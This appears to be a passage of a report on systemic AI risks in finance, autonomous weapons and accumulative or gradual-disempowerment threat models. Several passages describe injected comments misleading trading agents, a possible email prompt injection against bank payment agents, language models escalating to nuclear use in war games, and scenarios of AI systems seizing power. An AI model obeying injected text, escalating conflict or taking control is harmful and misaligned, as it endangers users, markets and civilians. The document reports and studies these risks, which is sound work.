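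*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) also suggests that AI traders are calmer than people. The language models in the study usually priced an asset close to its real value and produced few bubbles. Their strategies also varied less than people's, which could be a problem if the shared strategy were wrong. But *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that markets with AI traders could behave in many different ways, and that it was hard to predict whether a bubble would form.

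### Do AI traders make the same mistakes?

Agents can make the same trade without copying each other, because they react to the same information in the same way. Ross and colleagues tested this by giving seven language models 64 trading scenarios, which varied recent price movements, analysts' opinions, and the gap between an asset's price and its real value. They then removed the part of each trade that this gap could explain and measured how similar the remaining parts were across models.

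More capable models were more alike in these remaining parts of their trades. Capability and whether two models came from the same company together accounted for about half of the variation between pairs of models. Coming from the same company made no clear difference by itself. Two strong models from different companies were more alike than two weak models from the same company, so a bank may gain less protection than it expects by buying from a second supplier.

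The similarity limits how far errors cancel out when many models trade. If each model's errors have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error across N models is:

(1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

The first part shrinks as the number of models grows, but the second does not. Ross and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a minimum of 0.010 for any number of models. By that estimate, ten models together would have a variance of about 0.011, about five times what it would be if their errors were independent.

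The link between capability and similarity is less certain than the statistics suggest. The seven models form 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent evidence. The models ranged from a very small one to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the strongest models available at the end of 2026 might behave differently.

Ross and colleagues then put AI agents into a simulated market for one asset, whose real value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. The other traders bought and sold at random, and as AI agents replaced them, the price stayed closer to the real value. When all the traders were AI agents, the price was off by about 1.3 to 2.1 on average, depending on the model. Agents that agree with each other can therefore make a market work better, as long as what they agree on is true.

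The result reversed when the researchers had each agent read eight comments in every round falsely claiming that the official estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. In markets with only AI agents, pricing errors rose to five to seven times those in a market of random traders. The share of trades that moved the price in the right direction fell from 100% to 68% for a Gemini model, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

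This was a harsh test because the comments told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, which made them closer to a prompt injection than to an ordinary rumour. The only contradictory information the agents saw was the estimate itself. Each market also contained only one type of AI model. The experiment shows that agents can all be misled by the same false story, but three models are too few to show that markets become riskier as models improve.

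The results are compatible with Hansen and Lee's. Hansen and Lee gave each participant a private hint, so traders who trusted their own hints would often disagree. Ross and colleagues gave every agent the same comments, so agents that trusted them made the same mistake. Real trading firms fall between these cases, since they read much of the same news but also pay for their own research.

### How a false headline could cause a crash

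*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) looked at how such a mistake might cause a sudden crash. Three recent models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google each sold their entire holding of a share after reading one fake headline. They did the same after reading a hoax press release from 2000, which had fooled human investors and cut the value of Emulex, a technology company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes.

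The researchers then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that behaved like the models. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run because all the sell orders arrived at almost the same time. Another simulation had no false news, but its agents tended to sell when prices fell. Adding 400 of these agents deepened a crash from 9.2%, about the size of the one in 2010, to 17.3%.

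The number of agents matters less than how much they hold compared with normal trading volume. Wang and Saxena report that Robinhood, a US broker popular with small investors, had more than 150,000 accounts for trading by AI agents by September 2026. If 150,000 accounts each sold $1,000 of the same stock at once, the sales would total $150 million. That could overwhelm the market for a small company's shares, but it would hardly move the share prices of the largest companies, where billions of dollars' worth of shares change hands each day.

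The simulations also leave out much of what turns a crash into a crisis. Ross and colleagues used a market with one asset, whose real value did not depend on its price. In a real crisis, a falling price can bankrupt a borrower or force a fund to sell other assets. Real traders would learn to exploit agents that sold too cheaply, which might stop a fall sooner. These gaps could make the simulated results too alarming or not alarming enough.

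The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, is building its own simulation with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, described in *Project Logos* (2026). The project will compare AI fund managers with ones that follow simple rules, and look for conditions that make their decisions more alike. It began in June 2026 and does not appear to have published results yet.

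### Could agents start a bank run?

An agent that manages a customer's savings might move them to another bank at the first sign of trouble, which may be exactly what the customer wants. If many agents did this within minutes, a bank would have less time to raise cash or reassure its customers than Silicon Valley Bank had.

Fu and colleagues tested how language models behave in this position. In each simulation, 15 depositors had money in one bank and decided over 12 rounds whether to withdraw it. All 15 used the same model and could not communicate. The bank would survive if enough of them stayed, but it had to sell assets at a discount once it ran out of cash. The researchers ran the simulation five times with each of seven models, and the bank failed in 77% of runs.

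They also simulated eight lenders deciding whether to renew their loans to a borrower that could repay them all if they waited. The borrower defaulted in 83% of runs. Nearly all the defaults came before the borrower's first assets matured, because lenders demanded their money early.

The researchers then let participants promise not to leave, and the simulation enforced their promises:

| Arrangement | Bank failures | Loan defaults |
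|---|---|---|
| No promises | 77% | 83% |
| The bank or borrower pays participants to stay | 46% | 49% |
| The bank or borrower asks for unpaid promises | 29% | 37% |
| Participants form their own group and promise to stay | 26% | 43% |

Early promises reassured the others. Payments worked less well because they added to the debt of the bank or borrower, so it offered them sparingly. Real creditors make similar agreements when a large company is in trouble, but arranging one among thousands of depositors during a run would be much harder.

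The high failure rates do not show that agents are more likely to panic than people. No people took part, and the researchers deliberately chose conditions in which the bank could easily survive or fail. When they made conditions more favourable, the bank still failed in 17 of 20 runs, but they repeated the test with only four models, none of which had saved the bank more than once in its first five attempts. Results also depended heavily on the model, and one from DeepSeek had saved the bank every time. The researchers did not test a mixture of models.

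The way the agents made decisions may also have made runs more likely. Each agent gave a probability of withdrawing, and the software used that probability to choose its action at random. An agent that gave a probability of only 5% in each of the 12 rounds would have a 46% chance of withdrawing at some point (1 − 0.95¹²). A real agent that was 95% sure it should stay would probably stay.

Rajan and Ruaño studied how a run might spread between banks. They used a language model to imitate human depositors, so their results do not directly show what depositors' agents would do. They simulated Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic (which failed in May 2023) and a safer regional bank, each with 50 depositors. The depositors could see their bank's finances and read posts from others. The researchers used Twitter data from March 2023 to set how news spread among the depositors.

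In the simulations, First Republic was much more likely to fail when it was linked to Silicon Valley Bank in two ways rather than one. It failed in 20% of simulations when the banks only shared some customers, in 5% when depositors only read each other's posts, and in 65% with both links. When bad news about Silicon Valley Bank also made First Republic look riskier, it failed in 85%. The simulations also had a tipping point, where a small increase in the effect of bad news could move First Republic from usually surviving to usually failing.

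The researchers got similar results when they replaced the language model with a simple formula. This suggests that the links between depositors caused the runs, rather than anything peculiar to AI. Agents could still strengthen those links. If customers of two banks used the same AI assistant, and it read the same alarming story about both banks, they might withdraw their money from both at once.

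Deposit insurance would weaken this effect. Insured depositors in the simulation withdrew less than half as often as uninsured ones. At Silicon Valley Bank, 94% of deposits were uninsured, far more than at most banks. The simulation also treated withdrawn money as having left the financial system, but most of it goes to other banks, which may be able to lend some of it back.

For now, the main obstacle to a bank run by AI agents is that few people seem to let agents move their money. Fu and colleagues give examples of AI systems that recommend investments or credit cards to millions of customers, but those customers still have to act on the recommendations themselves. A popular assistant that told all its users to withdraw their money from a bank could still cause a run, though more slowly.

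### Cyberattacks and shared suppliers

Attackers can use AI agents against banks that don't use any themselves. AI agents can already find weaknesses in software and combine several of them into an attack. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, discussed this in a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*. She said attackers may soon have similar tools to defenders, because freely available models may be only four to eight months behind the best private ones.

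Banks depend on many of the same suppliers for computing, software and payments, as well as on electricity and telephone networks, so fixing a weakness at one bank is not enough. Adrian added that attackers look for the weakest target, which may be a small bank or one in a poorer country without access to the best AI models. Rushed fixes can also cause failures, as some officials believe happened at several US banks in November 2026.

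A supplier could also fail by accident, as CrowdStrike did in 2024. If an AI company that supplies many banks had an outage, the damage would depend on what the banks used its models for. If a bank only used them for research, its analysts would lose an afternoon of work, but if an agent approved the bank's payments and nobody remembered how to do so without it, other banks might not get their money.

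An attack can be harder to recover from than a market crash. In 2010, buyers could see that shares were cheap, and prices recovered by themselves. If attackers have altered a bank's records, nobody may know how much its customers own until engineers rebuild its systems. Meanwhile, worried customers might withdraw money from other banks that use the same supplier. The outages of November 2026 were too short to test this. Breeden suggested considering whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic services in an emergency, as Ukrainian banks have prepared to do since 2022.

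Embedded agents give attackers another way into banks, since a prompt injection in a customer's email could trick an agent that reads the email and can make payments. The same message might work at every bank with a similar agent. No such attack on several banks is publicly known, but each part of the attack has worked separately in tests or real incidents.

### What officials think

Breeden called cyber risk the most immediate AI threat to financial stability. She said that trading firms currently use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly. Her description of trading firms is based on a review of how people in the industry use AI, which may miss firms that keep their methods secret and provides little information about small investors, such as Robinhood's customers. She also said that agents used for shopping and payments have mainly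 recommended purchases and left people to complete them.

Adrian ranked the dangers differently. He worried that trading agents might learn to collude, for example by keeping prices favourable to themselves, and that regulators might not notice because the agents' strategies would be hard to understand and could change quickly. He also asked how AI systems that approve loans would behave in a recession, since most have worked only in good times. If a bank's agents had misjudged thousands of similar loans, the bank would discover all the mistakes in the same downturn.

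Later statements support Breeden's ranking. On August 31, 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published a letter from its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also the governor of the Bank of England. In its summary, the board called the effect of the most advanced AI models on cyber risk its "most immediate concern" (Financial Stability Board, 2026). Bailey urged banks and technology suppliers to prepare for disruption at several firms at once, Martin (2026) reported in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*.

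Central bankers know more than outsiders about how banks work and what attacks they face. But their ranking is a judgement about which danger is nearest, so it does not mean that a crisis caused by trading agents would be less severe. They have not published probabilities for any of these dangers.

Officials also worry that AI companies' share prices could fall. The Financial Stability Board returned to this concern in November 2026, warning that companies had borrowed heavily to invest in AI and might struggle to repay if it earned less than they expected, according to 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026). Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026) reported similar concerns at the European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve the same week. Such a fall could cause a financial crisis even if every AI agent worked perfectly.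 It would come from investors' expectations and companies' debts, not from an agent's error growing into a systemic failure.

### One risk at two scales?

The risk of everyday harm from AI agents overlaps with the risk of a failure of the financial system, most closely for cyberattacks and technical breakdowns. An agent with an access token that grants too many permissions can delete a small company's bookings, as happened at PocketOS, or damage the records of a bank that handles payments for hundreds of other banks. The mistake and much of the remedy are the same in both cases, but many more organisations depend on the bank's system.

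The connection to everyday harms is much weaker for market crashes and bank runs, because agents can cause these without making what their owners would call a mistake. Preventing every accidental deletion would therefore do almost nothing to stop them. An agent that sells when prices fall may be following a sensible instruction to limit losses, and one that withdraws savings from a shaky bank may save its owner's money. A firm could test its trading agent thousands of times, find nothing wrong with it, and still contribute to a crash when many other firms' agents sold at the same time.

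The severity of the risk depends largely on how much money agents can move without a person's approval. Breeden's account suggests the amount is still small at trading firms, and there seem to be no public figures for bank deposits. Regulators could collect both figures from the firms they supervise. A rapid rise in either figure would be a better warning sign than a rise in the number of agents, because most agents cannot move any money.

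## How do autonomous weapons compare as a danger?

A mistake by an autonomous weapon usually does far worse damage than one by an embedded agent, because armies use these weapons to kill and nobody can undo a death. But so far there is little public evidence of strikes in which software chose the target, and people still pilot most of the drones in current wars. The larger fear is that armed forces could use autonomous weapons in great numbers, or that two rival states' weapons could react to each other.

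### How an autonomous weapon works

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action after someone activates it. In a small drone, a camera feeds images to an onboard computer. A recognition program trained on labelled pictures draws a box around each object it detects and assigns the object a label, such as "truck", and a confidence score. If the label is on a list of permitted targets and the score is high enough, the guidance program steers the drone into the object. People choose the list, the minimum score, the search area and the launch time, and the software selects the individual target.

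A person steers a remotely piloted drone by video until impact. The enemy can prevent this by jamming the radio link, which is a major reason armies want autonomy. With many drones now, the pilot picks a target and software steers the last stretch if the link drops. These drones aren't autonomous weapons under the definition above, because a person selects the target.

Software that only recommends targets leaves the decision to strike to an officer. It might search phone records and aerial images for suspected fighters and give officers a list. But if the officer approves each name without checking it, the human decision adds little protection.

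Some older weapons also meet the definition. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically. These have caused less controversy because they mostly fire at missiles rather than people.

### Use in current wars

Drones account for over 95% of strikes in the war in Ukraine, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, the country's former defence minister (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). The figure covers all drones, so it does not show how many select their own targets. УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from September, describes AI that helps drones navigate and recognise targets despite jamming but cannot yet fully replace the operator.

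In the best-documented recent allegation, Ukrainian investigators believe that AI chose the final target of a small Russian drone that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which cites the New York Times, the drone was heading for a petrol station but hit a wall, and the wreckage killed the civilians. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reported that the investigators found an Nvidia computing module in the wreckage, with still-readable object-recognition code.

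The code is much stronger evidence than a witness's description of how a drone flew. It shows that the drone could recognise objects, but a pilot might still have picked the target before the software took over. Ukraine is also a party to the war, and outsiders would need the code and any flight records to check its conclusion.

The evidence from an earlier case in Libya is weaker. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that Turkish-made drones had hunted retreating fighters there in 2020, and that their makers had programmed them to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that the drones had operated that way or that they had killed anyone.

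In Gaza, the dispute is about software that recommends targets. Citing six unnamed intelligence officers, the magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that an Israeli program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. Israel's military denied using AI to identify militants and said its tools only helped analysts cross-check information.

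### Killing the wrong people

A drone with accurate recognition software can still hit many civilians if most of the vehicles it scans are civilian. Suppose it passes 1,000 vehicles, ten of them military, and its software labels 99% of each kind correctly. It will identify about ten military vehicles, but it will also mistake about ten of the 990 civilian ones for military. If it attacks every vehicle labeled military, about half of its attacks will hit civilians. Poor light, smoke or enemy camouflage could make the result worse.

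In a related mistake in 2003, the computer of a US Patriot air-defence battery near Iraq classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The human crew made the final decision, but they had only about a minute and no independent way to check the classification. They accepted it and fired, killing both airmen.

The best rebuttal is that people also make terrible mistakes, often because they are afraid. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a robot could wait longer before firing because it has no life to protect, and so might eventually kill fewer civilians than soldiers do.

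Arkin's claim is plausible for narrow tasks such as shooting down missiles, but much less convincing in a town, where a lawful attack may depend on whether a man with a rifle is surrendering. Nobody has published a comparison of civilian deaths from autonomous and human-controlled strikes under similar conditions, so the claim remains untested. A more accurate weapon also would not protect civilians from a commander who wants to attack them.

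### Cheap mass attack

Autonomy could let a small group launch a very large attack. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia in trucks and attacked airbases that held long-range bombers. President Volodymyr Zelensky said each drone had its own pilot. At that ratio, an attack with 10,000 drones would need 10,000 pilots. If the drones could find targets by themselves, a few dozen people might be enough.

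Large numbers can also overwhelm defences. If a city's defences stop 95% of incoming drones, an average of one drone gets through in an attack of 20, and 500 get through in an attack of 10,000, even if the defenders never run out of ammunition. Some researchers therefore regard swarms of small anti-personnel drones as potential weapons of mass destruction. Software that selected victims by appearance could make it easier to attack one ethnic group.

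Even without needing pilots, an attacker would have to buy and arm 10,000 drones, move them within range and hide the preparations. Small drones carry little explosive, and walls or nets stop many of them. Governments that want to kill on this scale already have artillery and bombs, so the added danger is greatest from smaller states and armed groups that can get drones but not enough trained pilots. No autonomous swarm is publicly known to have killed large numbers of people.

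### Escalation between states

Two states' autonomous weapons could start a fight that neither government wanted, much as trading programs can move prices by reacting to each other. One side's patrol drone might classify a sudden turn by the other's as an attack and fire, and more weapons might respond before a commander understood what had happened.

People have sometimes stopped such a sequence. In 1983, Soviet satellites wrongly indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would probably involve far more missiles. A system that responded automatically to the satellites' signal would have acted on the false alarm.

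Unmanned weapons can make it easier to back down. After Iran shot down a US surveillance drone in June 2019, President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. There is no known case of two states' autonomous weapons starting a battle by themselves. The danger probably depends more on whether commanders have time to treat the first shot as an accident than on autonomy itself.

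### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested how language models behave as leaders in a crisis. These experiments matter if officials ask language models for advice, but they have little bearing on the recognition software in a drone. In two early studies published in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues and Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models tended to escalate and could be more aggressive than human experts. Developers have since replaced those models several times.

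In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 war games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led a fictional nuclear power. On every turn, it assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at once. Nuclear-level actions had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming more extreme than the model had chosen, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

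At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attacks occurred three times. Gemini chose one, and the accident rule turned lesser nuclear actions by GPT-5.2 into the other two. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline but did so in every game with one.

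The rules help explain these results. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Civilian deaths did not affect who won. A person playing to win might also have escalated, but Payne had no human players for comparison. Payne cautions that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions about every finding.

A much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found more restraint. It asked eight models each of 9,514 questions five times. The questions came from 151 scenarios, with the country and wording varied. In the scenarios about a crisis or conflict, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8–23% of answers, depending on the model, but each chose to use them in less than 2%.

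This differs from Payne's 95% partly because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted games in which either side used a nuclear weapon at any point. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it (1 − 0.98³¹). The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the rules and models, and from how each side reacted to the other's earlier moves.

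The models' answers were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, and in 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that this difference need not be bias, since countries have different nuclear policies. The questions were multiple choice, the models could not consult allies or ask for more information, and the study had no human answers for comparison.

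Small changes in wording can matter even more. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country facing an opponent that could not retaliate. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs when prompted in English and in none when prompted in Japanese. With the English prompt, it recommended a launch in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Five other models recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language.

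Touchent's task was deliberately artificial. It presented the decision as a move in a board game, did not mention civilians, and guaranteed that a launch would win. The results can't show how often a model would recommend a real strike, but they show that a safety test in one language may not predict behaviour in another.

The experiments give good reason not to rely on one model's answer in a crisis, but they are a poor basis for estimating the chance of nuclear war. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control over nuclear use. The other two are North Korea and Israel.

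### The law and the treaty talks

The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. Commanders must distinguish fighters from civilians, take precautions, and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. But no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and states disagree about whether existing law is enough.

States have mainly discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts began formal talks in 2017, and in 2023 states asked it to draft elements of a possible agreement by the end of 2026. Decisions need consensus, so any state can block them.

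In September 2026 the group adopted a report that Løvold called heavily watered down in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). According to Løvold, most states at the convention's review conference in Geneva that November at first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Russia then refused to accept the word "negotiate", and early on November 21 states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding.

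Løvold campaigns for a treaty, but Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the result to US and Russian opposition. Talks can continue, but either country can still veto binding rules.

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, but its resolutions are not binding. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution calling for further talks on autonomous weapons, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. The United States joined the opponents in a November 2025 committee vote on the next resolution. Supporters could negotiate a treaty without the major military powers, as states did for landmines in 1997. Such a treaty would not bind countries that refused to join, though it might still make the weapons less acceptable.

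US policy does not ban autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before use. The directive does not require a person to approve each target.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over whether an AI company can forbid military uses that the law allows. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon under a 2024 contract. According to ASIS International's *Legal Report*, the contract barred their use for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use", and on February 26 Anthropic refused.

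Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly because it considered current models too unreliable. In a statement that Built In reproduced, it said using these models in such weapons would endanger both soldiers and civilians. The tests of office agents described earlier give some support to the concern about reliability, since models often succeed at a task once and fail when they repeat it.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), Hegseth declared on March 3 that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results.

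In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government had acted illegally. She found that it wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel supply chain risk designation under a different law. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing permitted work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, argued that openly enforcing a contract's limits is not the kind of risk the law covers.

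Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought in late November that the court would probably agree to do so. Neither ruling decides whether autonomous weapons are lawful, but the dispute shows that a supplier's limits are a fragile safeguard, because a government can switch to another supplier.

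### Comparison with embedded agents

| | Autonomous weapons | Embedded agents |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to harm | Users mean to destroy something; the error is hitting the wrong target | Users want useful work; harm comes from mistakes or attackers |
| Reversibility | Deaths are permanent | Owners can often restore data or money, but not privacy |
| Number of deployments | Unknown; few public cases of software choosing the target | Millions of actions, mostly in software work |
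| Who can stop the system | The operator, if the weapon has a working link | The owner or the model's supplier, if they notice in time |
| Existing rules | The laws of war, but no dedicated treaty | Ordinary law on contracts, privacy and liability, and some AI laws |

The difference in intent affects which safeguards make sense. A company can limit the damage an agent can do by not letting it delete anything. Making a weapon harmless would defeat its purpose, so an army has to restrict where, when and against what the weapon operates.

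A weapon can also be harder to stop because of how it is designed. Railway could add a delay to every deletion, but a drone built to keep working despite jamming may be unable to receive an order to turn back. A time limit or a boundary the drone cannot cross would still help, as long as its clock and navigation work.

One reason to focus on embedded agents is that more of them are deployed, but each failure of an autonomous weapon is more severe, which is a reason to focus on weapons instead. Existing rules complicate the comparison, because an army can often keep its mistakes secret, while a business that loses customers' data may face lawsuits. The European Union's AI Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes, so the law that covers an office agent may not apply to a more dangerous system.

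### Commercial models in military work

The two kinds of danger overlap when armed forces use commercial AI models for planning or intelligence. According to a timeline by Hendrix, The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that the US was using Claude in its war against Iran. That does not mean Claude selected targets or controlled weapons. A model might summarise intercepted messages, translate documents or compare plans, much as it would in an office.

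A clerical error can be deadly in a military setting. In May 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people and causing a diplomatic crisis. The US government said intelligence officers had mislocated the intended target, a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases they used to check it did not show the embassy's current location. China did not accept this explanation. No AI agent was involved, but an agent that maintained such a database could make the same kind of error, and an officer might have no reason to question it.

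A ban on weapons that select their own targets would not prevent this, because a person would still order the strike. The most useful safeguards would be closer to those for an embedded agent: a record of where each fact came from, limits on what the agent can change, and a check against a source the agent did not write.

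## Can many smaller harms add up to a catastrophe?

Smaller harms from AI could add up to a catastrophe if they weakened a society's resilience faster than people could rebuild it. Philosophers and AI researchers have described several ways this might happen, but there is little evidence so far that it is happening. Most recorded accidents with embedded agents fit the idea poorly, because someone repaired the damage fairly quickly. Lost skills, missing backups and declining trust fit it better, because they make it harder to recover from the next accident.

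### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk is the possibility of a catastrophe in one abrupt event, usually caused by a single superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up through many less severe disruptions, which gradually weaken a society's resilience (its ability to absorb a shock and recover) until a triggering event causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this with climate change, where emissions that each seem minor add up to a large effect.

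Toby Ord takes the decisive view. In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, he reserves the term "existential catastrophe" for one decisive moment and excludes a series of events that are terrible only when added together. The two positions are close, because Ord is defining catastrophe while Kasirzadeh is explaining what causes it. If decades of damage left a society so fragile that a single blackout destroyed it, Ord could call the blackout the decisive moment. Kasirzadeh could reply that even if that blackout had been prevented, the society would still have been vulnerable to the next one.

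Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm MISTER" scenario is set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and eroded trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and fabricated news has made rational public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable markets, and years of disinformation hamper efforts to restore order. Governments are too busy with crises at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

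The trigger in this story, blackouts on three continents, would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so the story doesn't show how much the earlier damage contributed. A smaller shock, one that today's societies would clearly survive, would illustrate the idea better.

To the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic is also evidence against her view, since scientists in that same connected world had vaccines within a year. She also mentions a weaker version of her hypothesis, which is easier to defend because it claims only that accumulated harms could cause a catastrophe, not that humanity would never recover.

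Accumulation is also much slower than a technical cascade. Over years, it changes how much damage a given failure would do, and a cascade could be the final step in that process.

### Several crises at once

Bales (2025) argues in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these harms will make each other much worse, and that the result could be an existential catastrophe. Suppose a cyberattack on hospitals would cause 10 units of harm by itself and a disinformation campaign would cause 5. If both happen together, and patients don't believe official messages about which hospitals are open, the total might be 25 instead of 15.

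Bales's main explanation for such interactions is that some harms reduce a society's capacity to deal with others. Job losses and inequality could cause unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies could use up money and staff, as Covid did in British hospitals. Wealthy people might be slow to act because they could buy protection from the consequences. Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what the problem is.

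From there, Bales sees three routes to an existential catastrophe. A small group could gain lasting control of a society. Competing organisations could hand most decisions to AI systems that pursue narrow interests or crude targets, such as economic growth above all else. Or AI systems could seize power more easily because the institutions that might have resisted them no longer worked well.

None of this requires superintelligent AI, at least at the start. Bales assumes that many governments and companies still share power and that change is slow enough for people to follow. The model deliberately leaves out AI's benefits, including better defences against cyberattacks. Bales compares the exercise to NASA listing ways a space mission could fail. Such a list is a sensible way to find dangers, but it doesn't show how likely they are.

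### Losing influence without an accident

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a decline that needs no accidents. It argues that governments and markets serve people reasonably well because people vote and choose what to buy, and because these institutions could not run without human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. This dependence on people is easy to overlook because it has always existed. For example, around 60% of US economic output has paid for labour for over a century.

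If AI did most of the work, a government could collect its taxes from AI companies and would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue and depend less on taxpayers. The comparison only partly supports their point, since Norway is rich in oil and has remained a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil.

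They expect this process to be hard to stop, because any firm or country that kept people in charge would lose out to its competitors. People would also stop learning skills they expected AI to take over, which would make AI more necessary. Remedies could backfire too. If the state supported everyone who had lost work to AI, those people would rely on a government that no longer needed them.

In the milder outcome, people live comfortably and the economy looks healthy, but people have little say in how society works. In the worse one, AI-run industries outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot meet their basic needs. In either case, every AI system could be doing what its owner asked, so preventing errors would not help.

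| | What gets worse | Timescale | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical cascade | The number of systems that have failed | Minutes to days | Engineers restore the service, sometimes after great damage |
| Accumulative risk | The ability to recover from shocks | Years or decades | A shock causes a collapse |
| Interacting crises | The capacity to handle several problems at once | Years or decades | A few people or AI systems gain lasting control |
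| Gradual disempowerment | People's influence over institutions | Years or decades | People permanently lose that influence, perhaps without any crisis |

### Rebuilding work around AI

In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) argues that the unreliability of today's agents protects people from an AI takeover, but that the effort to make agents reliable could create a slower danger. A takeover would require AI systems to carry out long plans without serious mistakes, and businesses don't yet trust them with even short plans. Skorburg cites research by Pan and colleagues, who surveyed and interviewed over a hundred people building agents. Of the agents in use for which the researchers had figures, 68% work for at most ten steps before a person steps in.

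Skorburg expects this gap to close, mostly because people will rebuild their work around what AI can do. Waymo's driverless taxis show how a restricted setting can help. The company started in parts of suburban Phoenix with sunny weather and new roads on a grid, and used what it learned there to improve the cars. By June 2026, its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver and had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads.

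A hospital might make its booking agent more reliable by accepting only standard online forms, and then close the telephone desk that handled everything else. The agent would make fewer mistakes, but the hospital would have no other way to book patients if the agent failed. Skorburg worries more about this kind of reorganization than about an AI rebellion, and considers handovers that people cannot easily reverse the most plausible source of existential risk.

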